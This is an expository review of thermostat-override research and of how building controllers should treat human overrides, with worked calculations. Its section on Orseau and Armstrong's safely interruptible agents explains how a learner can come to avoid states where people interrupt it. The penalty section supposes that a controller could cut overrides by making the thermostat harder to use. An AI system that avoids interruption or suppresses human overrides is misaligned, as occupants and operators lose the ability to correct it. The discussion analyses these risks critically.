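Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from 27,764 thermostats, mostly in the United States, covering all seasons up to September 2018. They measured the time from one setpoint change, whether the schedule or a person made it, to the next manual change. They counted only cases in which motion sensors suggested that somebody had been at home throughout, and only waits of less than two hours. Their main analysis covered 1,410 homes with a single occupant, but the full dataset gave similar medians:

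| Size of the manual change | Season | Median wait, one occupant | Median wait, all homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°F (1.1°C) | Heating | 28 min | 30 min |
| 8°F (4.4°C) | Heating | 15 min | 17 min |
| 2°F (1.1°C) | Cooling | 28 min | 29 min |
| 8°F (4.4°C) | Cooling | 15 min | 18 min |

The sizes in these figures are those of the changes people chose to make, not those a schedule or utility imposed on them. The medians leave out everyone who did nothing, so they do not mean that half of all households will reject a 2°F setback within half an hour. To predict overrides, a utility needs to know how many people will override as well as how quickly.

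More than half of the changes replaced a setting that the user had chosen earlier, so they were not disagreements with the automation. Some people may have been searching for a comfortable temperature, and others may have believed that a higher setting heats the house faster, as opening a valve further would. About a fifth of users followed an initial change with several more in a row. In single-occupant homes, 24% of the changes came within ten minutes of the previous one, often before the room could have warmed or cooled much. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people saw or heard the thermostat change, or knew the schedule and anticipated it.

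Only 57% of manual changes in the heating season and 58% in the cooling season increased energy use, so people were not always asking for more heating or cooling. Someone who turns the heating down before leaving for work, for example, is overriding the schedule but is not necessarily too warm.

### Why one study found 13% and another 35%

Demand-response events make it easier to see what people are reacting to, because the utility imposes a known change at a known time. In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021) examined 6,389 North American thermostats in summer 2019. Events typically began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and users overrode 12.9% of them. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) also used ecobee's donated data but reported that users overrode 35% of events.

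Different definitions of an override can produce a gap this large. Sarran and colleagues counted events that users interrupted before the planned end. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) used a broader definition for 990 thermostats, most of them probably in Canada, in summers up to 2019. They counted each home's participation as a separate event, so one signal sent to 976 homes counted as 976 events. Of their 1,509 events, 581 (38.5%) ended with the thermostat at a setting that differed from its schedule.

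That total includes both households that interrupted an event and households that had set a manual "hold" beforehand and then let the event run to its end. Tomat and colleagues report that only about 13% were interruptions, and they note that this agrees with Sarran and colleagues. Their wording doesn't make clear whether this is 13% of all events or 13% of the 581, which would be only 5% of all events. If it is 13% of all events, counting only interruptions gives roughly Sarran and colleagues' rate, and counting the holds as well gives close to 35%. The difference in definitions is therefore a likely explanation for the gap, although the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

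A hold set before an event matters to a utility because the home may start the event cooler and will return to the chosen setting afterwards. Such a hold is weaker evidence that the household objected. Tomat and colleagues interpret these holds as preparation, since participants received notice a day ahead, but people also set holds on ordinary days.

In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (2026) ran 54 events in 63 Californian households between February 2023 and July 2025. They recorded whether each thermostat completed the event, left it early, rejected the signal or failed to respond, which a single override rate can obscure. Thermostats rejected a summer signal if they were switched off or in heating mode, and those that did so consistently nearly always belonged to people who operated them by hand. Thermostats that failed to respond had usually lost their internet connection.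 Neither outcome means that an occupant became too hot and left the event. For the same reason, the 72.7% average participation advertised in ecobee's *Grid Resiliency* does not imply that 27.3% of users overrode.

### What predicts an override

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, covered about 5,000 enrolled households. Indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type, previous overrides and previous exposure to demand flexibility events helped to predict overrides. Semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates. Housing type may be a proxy for factors such as insulation, income or who pays the bill.

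Sarran and colleagues found a similar set of predictors: outdoor temperature, the length of the event, earlier experience of demand response and how often the household normally changed its setpoint. The influence of normal habits complicates the interpretation of every override rate. Single occupants in Kane and Sharma's data changed their thermostats 0.9 times a day on average. If they spread those changes evenly over 16 waking hours, the chance of at least one change in any three-hour period would be

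1 − e^(−0.9 × 3/16) = 16%

*Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) puts the usual rate at about one override every two days, which gives a background rate of 9% for an afternoon event. The actual rate may be lower, because changes cluster in the morning and evening and many people are out at 3 p.m. Even so, some of the 12.9% were probably changes people would have made without an event. Comparing event days with similar ordinary days would show how many.

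The rise in indoor temperature during an event does not appear to be the main cause of users' adjustments. In Tomat and colleagues' data, homes warmed by 0.6°C during the first three hours of events that users adjusted and by 0.7°C during the others. Bourg and colleagues found that opt-outs stayed steady as the weather got hotter, while rejections fell, presumably because more people had their air conditioning on. Counting rejections as overrides could therefore make people seem more cooperative in hot weather.

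Utilities often cool homes before an event to try to prevent overrides. Bourg and colleagues found slightly more opt-outs on days with precooling, and some participants told a separate team from the University of California, Davis, that they noticed the temperature more after a precooled period. Both the difference and the sample were small, so this is a reason to test precooling rather than abandon it. Repeated notifications may also have annoyed people. In one two-week test, the system sent a new command every hour and notified participants up to seven times per control period. No thermostat completed all its commands on any test day.

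Utility programmes routinely remove participants who opt out often, which can make opt-outs look rarer than they are. The remaining participants have a lower override rate even if nobody has become more willing to accept the events.

### The claim that overrides lose half the savings

Méndez and colleagues write that overrides eliminate "nearly half" of the potential load reduction in programmes where utilities control thermostats directly. They cite Kane and Sharma and a 2021 study by Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner, but the figure does not appear to come from either. Kane and Sharma had too few demand-response events to analyse. Huchuk's study concerned everyday departures from a schedule, and he writes in *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021) that these affected energy use less than people may assume. Méndez and colleagues also write that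 the size of the imposed setpoint change predicts when people override, but Kane and Sharma measured the size of the change occupants made themselves.

*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, 2022) studied 403 ecobee thermostats in a Southern California Edison programme in 2019. About 15% of participants left each demand response event, yet overrides reduced the savings in cooling load by 50%. The 50% is partly a modelling result because it relies on a prediction of how much electricity the air conditioners would use.

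A small share of overrides can greatly reduce an event's savings because an air conditioner uses more power after an override than it would have on a normal afternoon. Suppose an event covers 100 homes whose air conditioners normally average 2 kW, and it saves 0.6 kW in each home that complies. Without overrides, the saving is 60 kW. If 15 households override and their air conditioners run at 3.5 kW to cool the warmed rooms, those homes use 22.5 kW more than normal, while the other 85 save 51 kW. The net saving is 28.5 kW, less than half of the original 60 kW. Bourg and colleagues observed that people who opted out tended to choose a setting about a degree beyond the one they had before the event, which would add to this effect.

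The loss grows as an event continues. As complying homes reach their new, warmer setpoint, their air conditioners start running again and save less. If each saves only 0.2 kW by the third hour, the 100 homes together use 5.5 kW more than they would have without an event. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav found that this reversal came after 160 minutes in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*. In *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023), they found that overrides hardly affected one-hour events but could remove 60% of a programme's value to grid reliability if events lasted three or four hours.

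Sarran and colleagues found a much smaller loss of load reduction. Bourg and colleagues report the study's figures for California in 2019 as an opt-out rate of 14.8% and an equal percentage loss. Craig and colleagues found almost the same opt-out rate in the same state and year, so the disagreement is probably about how much electricity homes use after an override. A loss of "nearly half" is therefore a fair description of one modelled programme but not a general rule.

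### Calculating the probability of an override

Kaspar and colleagues built a model that uses the indoor temperature to estimate the chance of an override in the next hour. They started with winter records from 701 Quebec homes and kept the 119 in which people were at least somewhat more likely to raise the setpoint when the house was colder. They classified 64 of these homes as "Average" and 55 as "Tolerant". The average indoor temperature when people raised the setpoint was 21.0°C in the Average homes and 19.2°C in the Tolerant homes.

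The model is a logistic regression, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bT)))

T is the indoor temperature in °C, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each group, time of day and direction of change. For an Average household raising its setpoint in the morning or evening, a = 17.8 and b = −1.03. At 19°C,

a + bT = 17.8 − 1.03 × 19 = −1.77
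p = 1 / (1 + e^1.77) = 0.15

The household therefore has about a 15% chance of turning up the heating in the next hour. Each further degree of cooling multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^1.03, or 2.8. For a Tolerant household at the same time of day, a = 12.1 and b = −0.82. The results for both groups are:

| Indoor temperature | Average household | Tolerant household |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 5.7% | 1.3% |
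| 19°C | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| 18°C | 32.3% | 6.5% |

A utility could use these probabilities to compare households before a three-hour winter event. If the temperature is 20°C in the first hour, 19°C in the second and 18°C in the third, the chance that an Average household makes no change is

(1 − 0.057) × (1 − 0.146) × (1 − 0.323) = 0.55

The chance of at least one override is therefore 45%, compared with about 11% for a Tolerant household. Asking every household for the same setback would concentrate the overrides in the Average group.

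The calculation probably overstates how well temperature explains overrides. Kaspar and colleagues left out 582 of the 701 homes because those homes showed no clear link between colder rooms and setpoint increases. They fitted the model to overrides in general, not to those during demand-response events. They acknowledge that it underestimates overrides at comfortable temperatures such as 20°C, where most overrides occur because homes spend so much time at them.

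Multiplying the hourly probabilities also assumes that only the current temperature matters, so a person who has been cold for three hours is assumed to be no more likely to override than someone who has just become cold. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a dissertation from Northeastern University, proposes that discomfort accumulates, much as Kelvin-hours do, until a person acts. Models based on this idea, fitted to individual users of 634 thermostats, predicted the timing of manual changes better than two alternatives on one measure of accuracy and about equally well on another.

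Kane and Sharma's medians do not fit the simplest version of this theory. Two degrees Fahrenheit for 30 minutes is one degree-hour, while 8°F for 15 minutes is two. If everyone acted at one degree-hour, the 8°F override would come after 7.5 minutes, not 15. One possible reason is that rooms take time to warm or cool, so a large setpoint change causes little discomfort at first.

Researchers have begun testing controllers on simulated people who override them. IBPSA-USA's *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* combines data from the 701 Quebec homes with RL control of ten simulated buildings. According to the paper, assuming people stay comfortable within a fixed range could overestimate how much demand response a real neighbourhood would provide.

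### Shared thermostats and weekend buttons

Office workers often share a thermostat, and it may be in a colleague's room. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) analysed 152 office zones in a five-storey university building in San Diego over 21 months. All the zones had wall thermostats, and in 82 of them occupants could also use a web application, also called Genie. Most people rarely used either control, and 81% of the zones had fewer than five interactions a month.

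The wall thermostat had a slider that normally moved the setpoint by up to 1°F and a button that turned on the HVAC for two hours at night or at the weekend. Of the survey respondents and interviewees, 74% knew about the slider but only 36% knew about the button. One worker who came in at weekends put up with the heat until somebody explained the button. Another had never believed the thermostat did anything. In earlier interviews, which Balaji and colleagues summarise, Karjalainen found office workers who did not know a thermostat existed or thought they were not allowed to use it.

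Settings on the most heavily used thermostats did not reliably show what any one person wanted. In one shared office, two people with conflicting preferences changed the setting several times a day, so averaging their choices would give a temperature that neither had asked for. All the heavily used thermostats also had an unusually wide adjustment range, 7.3°F in either direction on average, because the building manager had widened it after complaints. People may have used these sliders more because they had a noticeable effect, or the manager may have widened the range where people were already unhappy.

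Some actions had little to do with feeling hot or cold at that moment. Heavy users tended to adjust the thermostat as soon as they arrived in the morning. One person repeatedly pressed the weekend button to keep the air conditioning running, mistakenly believing that a motion sensor had switched it off. Another adjusted both Genie and the wall thermostat because they were unsure how the two worked together, and a third set the wrong temperature when the mouse slipped. Some thermostats recorded changes that nobody had made, including frequent ones in the middle of the night and an impossible jump of 12°F. The researchers excluded these faulty devices, but a controller that learned from the raw log would have treated the faults as occupants' requests.

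In a different office study, by Liu, Gunay and Ouf, temperature also did not explain many deliberate changes. Kaspar and colleagues report that setpoint increases by 7 of the study's 20 occupants had little or no correlation with indoor or outdoor conditions.

### What silence can mean

Some occasional users of Genie said they rarely opened it because their offices were usually comfortable. But Balaji and colleagues' survey respondents rated their comfort with the wall thermostats at only 2.9 out of 5, so infrequent use did not necessarily mean that people were satisfied.

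The room may also be empty, which is hard to tell from motion sensors. They can miss someone reading on a sofa, so an occupied room can look empty in the data. Kane and Sharma cite a test in which such sensors detected people only 33% of the time when they were present. Kane and Sharma filled gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections, while Tomat and colleagues did not use the occupancy data.

Habit can keep a setting in place for years. Méndez and colleagues classed 63.4% of their Californian households as "Passive Default" because they used only the factory schedules, with similar temperatures in each. Their settings did not drift between 2017 and 2025 and did not visibly respond to the pandemic in 2020, when many people began spending all day at home. The households may have been satisfied or may have found the thermostat too hard to program. Méndez and colleagues say their data cannot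 distinguish between such explanations. An override can also persist through habit. *Smart Thermostats and Consumer Behavior*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes people who set a hold and then forget to cancel it.

People cannot use a control they do not know about, and they have little reason to try one they think is useless. One worker in the Genie building taped a folder to the ceiling to block cold air, and others used space heaters, even in summer. A log of thermostat changes would not record the discomfort of anyone who relied only on these remedies, so the people with the worst temperature control may produce the fewest overrides.

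A rough calculation suggests that leaving the thermostat alone is weak evidence that a worker is satisfied. Suppose 38% of workers are dissatisfied with the temperature, as in the American offices that Parkinson and colleagues surveyed, and 74% know about the thermostat, as in the Genie building. If half of the dissatisfied workers who know about it use it, and satisfied workers never do, 14% of all workers will change the setting. Among the other 86%, 28% will still be dissatisfied, compared with 38% of all workers.

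Only 106 of Genie's 220 users ever sent feedback through its feedback button, and 36 of those 106 did so just once. Most messages came from people who were uncomfortable, and some revealed faults that a setpoint log would not have shown, such as a room at 64°F when its occupant had already chosen the maximum setting of 73°F. To learn about the people who send nothing, a building manager would have to ask occupants directly, at times that do not depend on whether they have complained.

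## How controllers use an override: as a disturbance, a preference or a penalty

Suppose a controller sets a home to 19°C at 6 p.m. and the occupant immediately turns the thermostat up to 21°C. Perhaps 19°C is always too cold for this person, or perhaps a guest has just arrived. Designers have to decide in advance what the software will do with the change, and most of their choices fit one of five designs:

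| Design | What the software stores | What it updates | When automatic control resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the override out | Only the warmer room temperature | Nothing on purpose | At the next decision |
| Hold it for a fixed time | 21°C and an expiry time | Nothing | When the hold expires |
| Treat it as a preference | 21°C, with the time and day | The schedule or preferred temperature | At the next scheduled change, with a new target |
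| Charge it as a cost | The command, the override and its cost | The estimated value of commanding 19°C | At the next decision or after a hold |
| Plan around it | The override and the conditions before it | A model of when this household overrides | Usually after the current event, with a different setback next time |

Real systems can combine these. A thermostat might hold 21°C for the evening and also raise tomorrow's schedule.

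### Leaving the override out

A controller with no record of overrides detects only that the room is warmer than expected. MPC can partly account for this because it measures the temperature and replans, but its next command may return the thermostat to 19°C. The occupant then has to override it again.

The omission can also corrupt the controller's model of the house. When it is 5°C outside, the British home from the first section needs 2.94 kW of heat to stay at 19°C and 3.36 kW to stay at 21°C. If the software records the 2.94 kW it planned and the 21°C it measured, it will estimate a thermal resistance of 5.4°C per kW instead of 4.8 and plan as if the house were 14% better insulated than it is.

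Many simulations leave out overrides by assuming that people stay comfortable within a fixed distance of the setpoint. In *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on ten simulated homes in a Montreal winter. They lowered the setpoints by 1.1°C during 25 peak periods and gave each home its own RL controller. Compared with ordinary thermostat schedules, electricity use in those periods fell by an average of 22% when nobody could override and 17% when simulated occupants could. The effect of overrides ranged from less than 1% in some homes to 34% in one, and another home used about 2% more electricity than under its ordinary schedule.

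*CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the simulator, gives a different account of the same experiment, in which the version without overrides also had no setbacks. If so, the gap between 22% and 17% would not measure the effect of overrides alone. But the original study describes and plots setbacks in both versions, so its account is more likely to be right.

Kane and Sharma note that in conventional demand response, utilities adjust their forecasts for weather but send every participant the same command, regardless of how sensitive each household is to a change.

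### Holding it for a few hours

On ecobee thermostats, a manual change can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or indefinitely. No single duration suits everyone. In Kane and Sharma's data, changes in the early evening typically lasted 1.5 to 3 hours, while late-evening changes often stayed in force for 6 to 12 hours. A four-hour hold would suit the early-evening changes, but if someone turned the heating down at 11 p.m., it would return to its schedule at 3 a.m.

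The simulated occupants in CityLearn v2 use a four-hour hold. Each hour of the Montreal experiment went as follows:

1. The home's controller chose what share of the heat pump's power to use.
2. A neural network predicted the new indoor temperature, using the previous 12 hours of data.
3. A logistic model, with the coefficients given in the previous section, calculated the chance that the occupant would change the setpoint.
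4. If the occupant did so, a second model chose a change of less or more than 0.5°C.
5. The new setpoint stayed in force for four hours, and then the schedule returned.

The controller could observe the current setpoint and the size of the override, but it kept no lasting record of what the occupant preferred. Kaspar and colleagues acknowledge that people whose preferences changed would have to reprogram the thermostat themselves.

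A fixed hold can be too short for a building that heats slowly. In one simulated home, the temperature dropped below 16°C, and the occupant raised the setpoint several times, reaching 22°C four hours later. The house took another five hours to warm to 22°C. By then the hold had expired and the setpoint was back just below 20°C, so the controller incurred a penalty for overheating, even though the occupant had asked for 22°C. Heating demand swung up and down as the controller tried to recover.

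The reward adds a further problem. With T for the room temperature and S for the current setpoint, it is

−|T − S|^a if T is more than 2°C below S
0 if T is below S by up to 2°C
−|T − S| if T is between S and 2°C above it
−|T − S|^b if T is more than 2°C above S

The exponents a and b range from 1 to 2, depending on the home. The gap below the setpoint saves energy without an energy term. But if the occupant raises the setpoint from 19°C to 21°C while the room is at 19°C, the controller incurs no penalty for leaving the room at 19°C. It would incur one only if the occupant then raised the setpoint above 21°C.

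Scoring comfort by distance from the setpoint also makes overrides look harmful, so forbidding them would improve the score without making anyone warmer. Across the ten homes, the hours spent more than 2°C from the setpoint rose from 298 without overrides to 955 with them. Kaspar and colleagues point out that part of this increase is an artefact, because an override changes the setpoint at once and the room takes time to reach it.

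### The credit problem

A learning controller has to work out which of its actions led to a good result, and an override can make it credit the wrong one. Suppose someone is home on four evenings out of five and always raises a 19°C setpoint to 21°C immediately. On a 5°C evening, heating the British home for an hour uses 0.98 kWh of electricity at 19°C and 1.12 kWh at 21°C. The objective adds 1 kWh for each kelvin-hour below 21°C, only when somebody is home.

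If the log contains only the controller's commands, it shows that "19°C" led to a comfortable room every evening. The average cost of that command is

0.8 × 1.12 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 1.09 kWh

Commanding 21°C costs 1.12 kWh, so the controller learns to keep commanding 19°C and leaves the occupant to correct it.

The obvious repair is to record the setting that the heating actually used, as with the equipment lockouts described earlier. On its own, this makes the error larger. Every evening with an override now counts as 21°C, so the only evidence about 19°C comes from evenings when the house was empty:

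| What the log records | Average cost of 19°C | Average cost of 21°C |
|---|---|---|
| The command only | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| The setting used only | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Neither: the true cost if nobody corrected 19°C | 2.58 | 1.12 |

The software needs to store its command, the setting that replaced it, who made the change and whether anyone was home. It can then learn that 19°C saves money when the house is empty but is a much worse choice when someone is home. It also has to count the override as evidence that 19°C was too cold, because the occupant's action made the room comfortable.

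The Montreal controllers avoid this form of the problem because they choose the heat pump's power, which the simulated occupant cannot change. An override changes their target, but their recorded action is still correct.

### Treating it as a new preference

A thermostat that learns preferences moves its own target toward the occupant's choice. A simple rule is

P ← P + α × (x − P)

where P is the learned temperature for that time of day, x is the temperature the occupant chose and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a single override to 21°C replaces the old 19°C entirely, so one evening with a guest can change the whole schedule. With α = 0.2, successive overrides to 21°C move the target to 19.4, 19.7, 20.0 and 20.2°C.

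A low learning rate protects against accidental overrides, but it can also leave the thermostat with a target that the occupant tolerates rather than prefers. If this occupant acts only when the temperature is more than 1°C too low, the overrides stop after the fourth, and the target stays 0.8°C below what the person wants.

The Nest, which combines machine learning with sensors, is the best-known thermostat of this kind. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people about living with one, ten of whom also took part in a three-week diary study. People liked the device overall but found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, mainly because the Nest could not infer the reasons for their actions and they struggled to understand how it worked. Some people developed workarounds.

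The study is 13 years old and the software has presumably changed since, but a setpoint change still doesn't show why the occupant made it. Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging" as one of the remedies. A button marked "just for tonight", for example, would let a thermostat use a high learning rate for ordinary changes without learning from the guest's visit.

A system trained to reproduce the setpoints people choose also has no way to take the cost of heating into account. Mozer rejected the approach for this reason in *The Neural Network House*, a 1998 paper, and instead penalized the system for overrides.

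### Charging for it

Mozer's system, called ACHE, controlled a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, built in 1905. Its objective was to minimise the long-run average of

discomfort cost + energy cost

with both in dollars. The inhabitants incurred a discomfort cost whenever they overrode ACHE's choice, and a "misery-to-dollars" factor set its size. Mozer explored two ways to find this factor. One estimated the productivity that people lose when the system ignores their wishes, and the other adjusted the factor over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

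ACHE's lighting controller ran in the real house. The first time somebody entered a room, ACHE left the light off. If the person switched it on, ACHE assigned a discomfort penalty to leaving it off and chose the lowest brightness on the next visit. Each time the person turned the light up, ACHE tried a brighter setting on the next visit. It usually found the lowest acceptable level in three or four visits.

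ACHE also "tested" the inhabitants by occasionally choosing a dimmer setting than the one it rated best. If nobody complained, it lowered the estimated cost of the dimmer setting, which could eventually become its normal choice. This method treats the lack of a complaint as consent, although the person may not have noticed the change or may not have wanted to get up. It also searches for the dimmest setting a person will accept without acting.

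Heating would be harder to learn this way. A light responds at once, so an override clearly concerns the latest decision. If someone turns up the heating at 8 p.m., the mistake may have been failing to start the furnace at 5 p.m. Mozer's team tested ACHE's heating controller only in simulation, using real occupancy and weather records. It had a lower combined cost than three alternative policies across a range of prices assigned to discomfort.

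Kaspar and colleagues considered penalizing every hour with an override but decided against it because they feared that the accumulating penalties would make the swings in heating worse. Their results therefore do not test the penalty design, even though overrides became rarer and smaller over ten rounds of training. Most of the large overrides occurred in the first few rounds. An untrained controller heats erratically, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to hold a temperature at all.

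### What a penalty encourages

Suppose a controller can choose 19°C or 21°C for the next hour, and each override costs it €c. At €0.30 per kWh, the higher temperature costs an extra 4.2 cents in the British home. The Quebec models from the previous section give the chance of an override in the morning or evening:

| Household | At 19°C | At 21°C | Penalty at which 21°C becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
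| Average | 14.6% | 2.1% | €0.34 |
| Tolerant | 3.0% | 0.6% | €1.75 |

With a penalty of €1 per override, the controller keeps the Average household at 21°C and the Tolerant one at 19°C. With a penalty of €2, it heats both to 21°C, even though the Tolerant household would rarely have objected to 19°C.

A penalty on overrides can therefore improve comfort, as intended, but the evidence is limited to a few cases. In a real house, ACHE learned to switch on lights that people wanted, but Mozer reports no measurements of the inhabitants' satisfaction. The Montreal controllers reduced overrides only among simulated people, and did so without a penalty.

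The same penalty can shift discomfort to people who seldom override. In the calculation above, a penalty of €1 per override leads the controller to keep the household that overrides more often warmer. That is reasonable if the other household prefers 19°C. But some people seldom override because they do not know how to use the thermostat, and the controller would leave them at 19°C too.

Utilities can already sort people this way. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* used a decision tree to classify households as "compliant" or "non-compliant" from their general habits, before they took part in any event. A utility that wanted fewer overrides could send its largest setbacks to the compliant group. The study shows that such sorting is feasible, but it does not show that any utility has used it to make compliant households colder.

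In the Montreal experiment, occupants of the five Tolerant homes made 444 of the 692 overrides, almost twice as many as those in the five Average homes. The Tolerant homes also spent more hours over 2°C away from their setpoints. The label "Tolerant" can mislead because it describes people who choose cooler rooms, and they may still object when a controller lets the temperature fall well below their choice. The homes also differed in size and insulation, so the type of occupant may not explain the whole difference.

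A controller could also reduce overrides by making the thermostat harder to use, but only if its actions included the thermostat's menus, limits, notifications or response time. One that sets only heat pump power cannot do this. The simulated occupants in CityLearn v2 can never lose access to their thermostat, so experiments there could not reveal the behaviour, and it remains a possibility for learned controllers. A product team with a target for its override rate would have the same incentive and more ways to act on it. Removing participants who opt out often, as utilities do, also lowers the rate without making anyone more comfortable.

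A safer objective would combine the override rate with direct surveys of occupants.

### Interruptions that should teach nothing

Sometimes a controller should not learn from an override. An engineer who switches off a boiler to repair a pump is not objecting to the temperature, so the controller should not learn to avoid what it was doing at the time.

Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, outdoor work looks less rewarding and the robot has more reason to stay indoors, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

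Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a)

Here π is the agent's normal policy and π_INT is the policy an interruption imposes, such as "switch off". I(s) is 1 if someone calls for an interruption and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

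Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning moves each estimate toward a target that includes the value of the best next action, while the target in SARSA, a similar method, includes the value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose the reward is −0.2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best next action is worth −1.0, but an engineer overrides it with one worth −1.4. Q-learning's target is −1.10 and SARSA's is −1.46, because the override lowers SARSA's target for the preceding action but doesn't affect Q-learning's.

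Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions can change what an agent learns to do. In their test case, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state where the reward is 1 per step but an interruption can send it back with no reward. With γ = 0.5, staying has a value of 1.8 and moving has a value of 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of moving falls below 1.75. SARSA then learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns that moving is better. SARSA avoids this problem if its update during an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead of the forced one.

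They also warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can introduce bias. The empty-house evenings in the credit problem above are an example.

Buildings violate several assumptions behind the proof:

- The proof needs a finite set of states that fully describe the situation. A thermometer does not show how much heat is in the walls, so two evenings with identical readings can turn out differently.
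- The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. No household would accept that in January, and the task itself changes as people move in or replace their windows.
- The agent must sometimes ignore an interruption so that it can keep exploring. Under one schedule in the proof, with its constant set to 1, θ is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. After 100 visits, the agent would still ignore one request in ten.
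- The reward has to be correct. Many occupants override a controller precisely because its objective has left out something they care about.

Orseau and Armstrong ask how to stop an agent from learning from interruptions, which suits maintenance and operator takeovers at chiller plants. But an occupant who overrides the controller because they are cold usually wants it to learn from the override. A building therefore needs to record which kind of override it received, because the right response to one kind is wrong for the other.

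The result also applies only where the override replaces the agent's action. In CityLearn v2, the override changes the setpoint that the controller observes, so the override is part of the environment. Even a Q-learning controller would learn to anticipate such overrides, and it could learn to prevent or provoke them if that raised its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open two questions that affect buildings. They do not know whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense. These methods include PPO, which several of the controllers described earlier use. Their solution also does not cover interruptions that the agent knows about in advance. If an engineer will shut down the heating for an hour at 2 a.m., the controller should warm the building beforehand rather than ignore the interruption.

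### Planning setbacks people will accept

Personalised demand response uses past overrides to decide how far to change each home's temperature. With the Quebec models, a utility could look for the lowest temperature at which a household has at most a 20% chance of overriding during a three-hour winter event. If the temperature stays constant, the chance in each hour must be no more than

1 − 0.8^(1/3) = 7.2%

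That gives 19.8°C for an Average household and 17.9°C for a Tolerant one. Their normal settings are about 21.25°C and 19.5°C, so both could accept a reduction of roughly 1.5°C. For these two groups, an equal setback from each home's own schedule would work nearly as well as a personalised one. Personalising is worthwhile only if individual households differ more than these groups do in the reduction they accept.

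Kane and Sharma note that people who want to save energy may already keep their homes at the edge of what they find comfortable, so a standard setback causes them the most discomfort. Others turn up the heating before an event to protect themselves. A plan based on what each household tolerates could spare the first group, but the second group's early heating would give it a misleading starting point.

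*Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response*, from Northeastern University, takes this approach to summer cooling, when utilities may raise setpoints by 2–6°F for hours at a time. It uses more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict what would happen if each household received a setback based on a model of its own comfort behaviour. The results are preliminary predictions rather than trial results. The models of individual users in *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* could supply the forecasts such a programme needs.

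ecobee's commercial eco+ software asks customers directly to choose a balance between comfort and savings, then combines their answer with the way their home heats up and cools down. Demand Side Analytics' *eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020), an evaluation that ecobee commissioned, describes a pilot of about 240,000 thermostats in which a randomly chosen group was invited to use the software. Demand response saved an average of 0.91 kW per participating thermostat in 2019 and 1.12 kW in 2020. The pilot shows that eco+ reduced demand, but because the control group was simply not invited, it doesn't show that personalised setbacks worked better than uniform ones would have.

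Scarce data limits any plan that relies on overrides alone. If a household overrides 13% of events, a winter with 25 events yields about three overrides. Past overrides help to predict later ones, but three are too few to estimate one household's limits reliably. A successful plan also yields less data, because people stop overriding when the setbacks are acceptable. The utility must then either test larger setbacks, as ACHE did with dimmer lights, or rely on old data.

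### Several people, and people who change

All five designs become harder to apply when people share a thermostat. Suppose one person wants 20°C and another wants 23°C. Under a fixed hold, whoever touched the thermostat last gets their way. A system that learns the average of all overrides gives more influence to the person who acts more often. If the first person makes three changes for each one by the second, the learned temperature is

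(3 × 20 + 23) / 4 = 20.75°C

A penalty on overrides has the same bias, because it costs the controller more to annoy the person who uses the dial most.

Much of the evidence avoids this problem. Kane and Sharma concentrated on people living alone to avoid having to separate the behaviour of several occupants. The Montreal simulation gave each home one pattern of override behaviour, even where the building model had two or three residents.

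Counting people instead of button presses would be fairer. Kane and Sharma mention Comfy, a commercial system that sets the temperature of shared offices from occupants' votes. Votes also make the credit problem easier, because "I am too cold" describes the person's wish separately from what the heating was doing. Ihianle and colleagues use votes this way in their 2026 personal comfort models, where "no change" is an explicit answer, so a controller does not have to infer it from silence. An earlier system from the same group used fixed rules to combine people's preferences and physiological measurements into one setpoint for a shared room. Neither approach removes the conflict. At 21.5°C, both people in the example are still 1.5°C from what they want, and a fan or a heater at one desk may help more than a better average.

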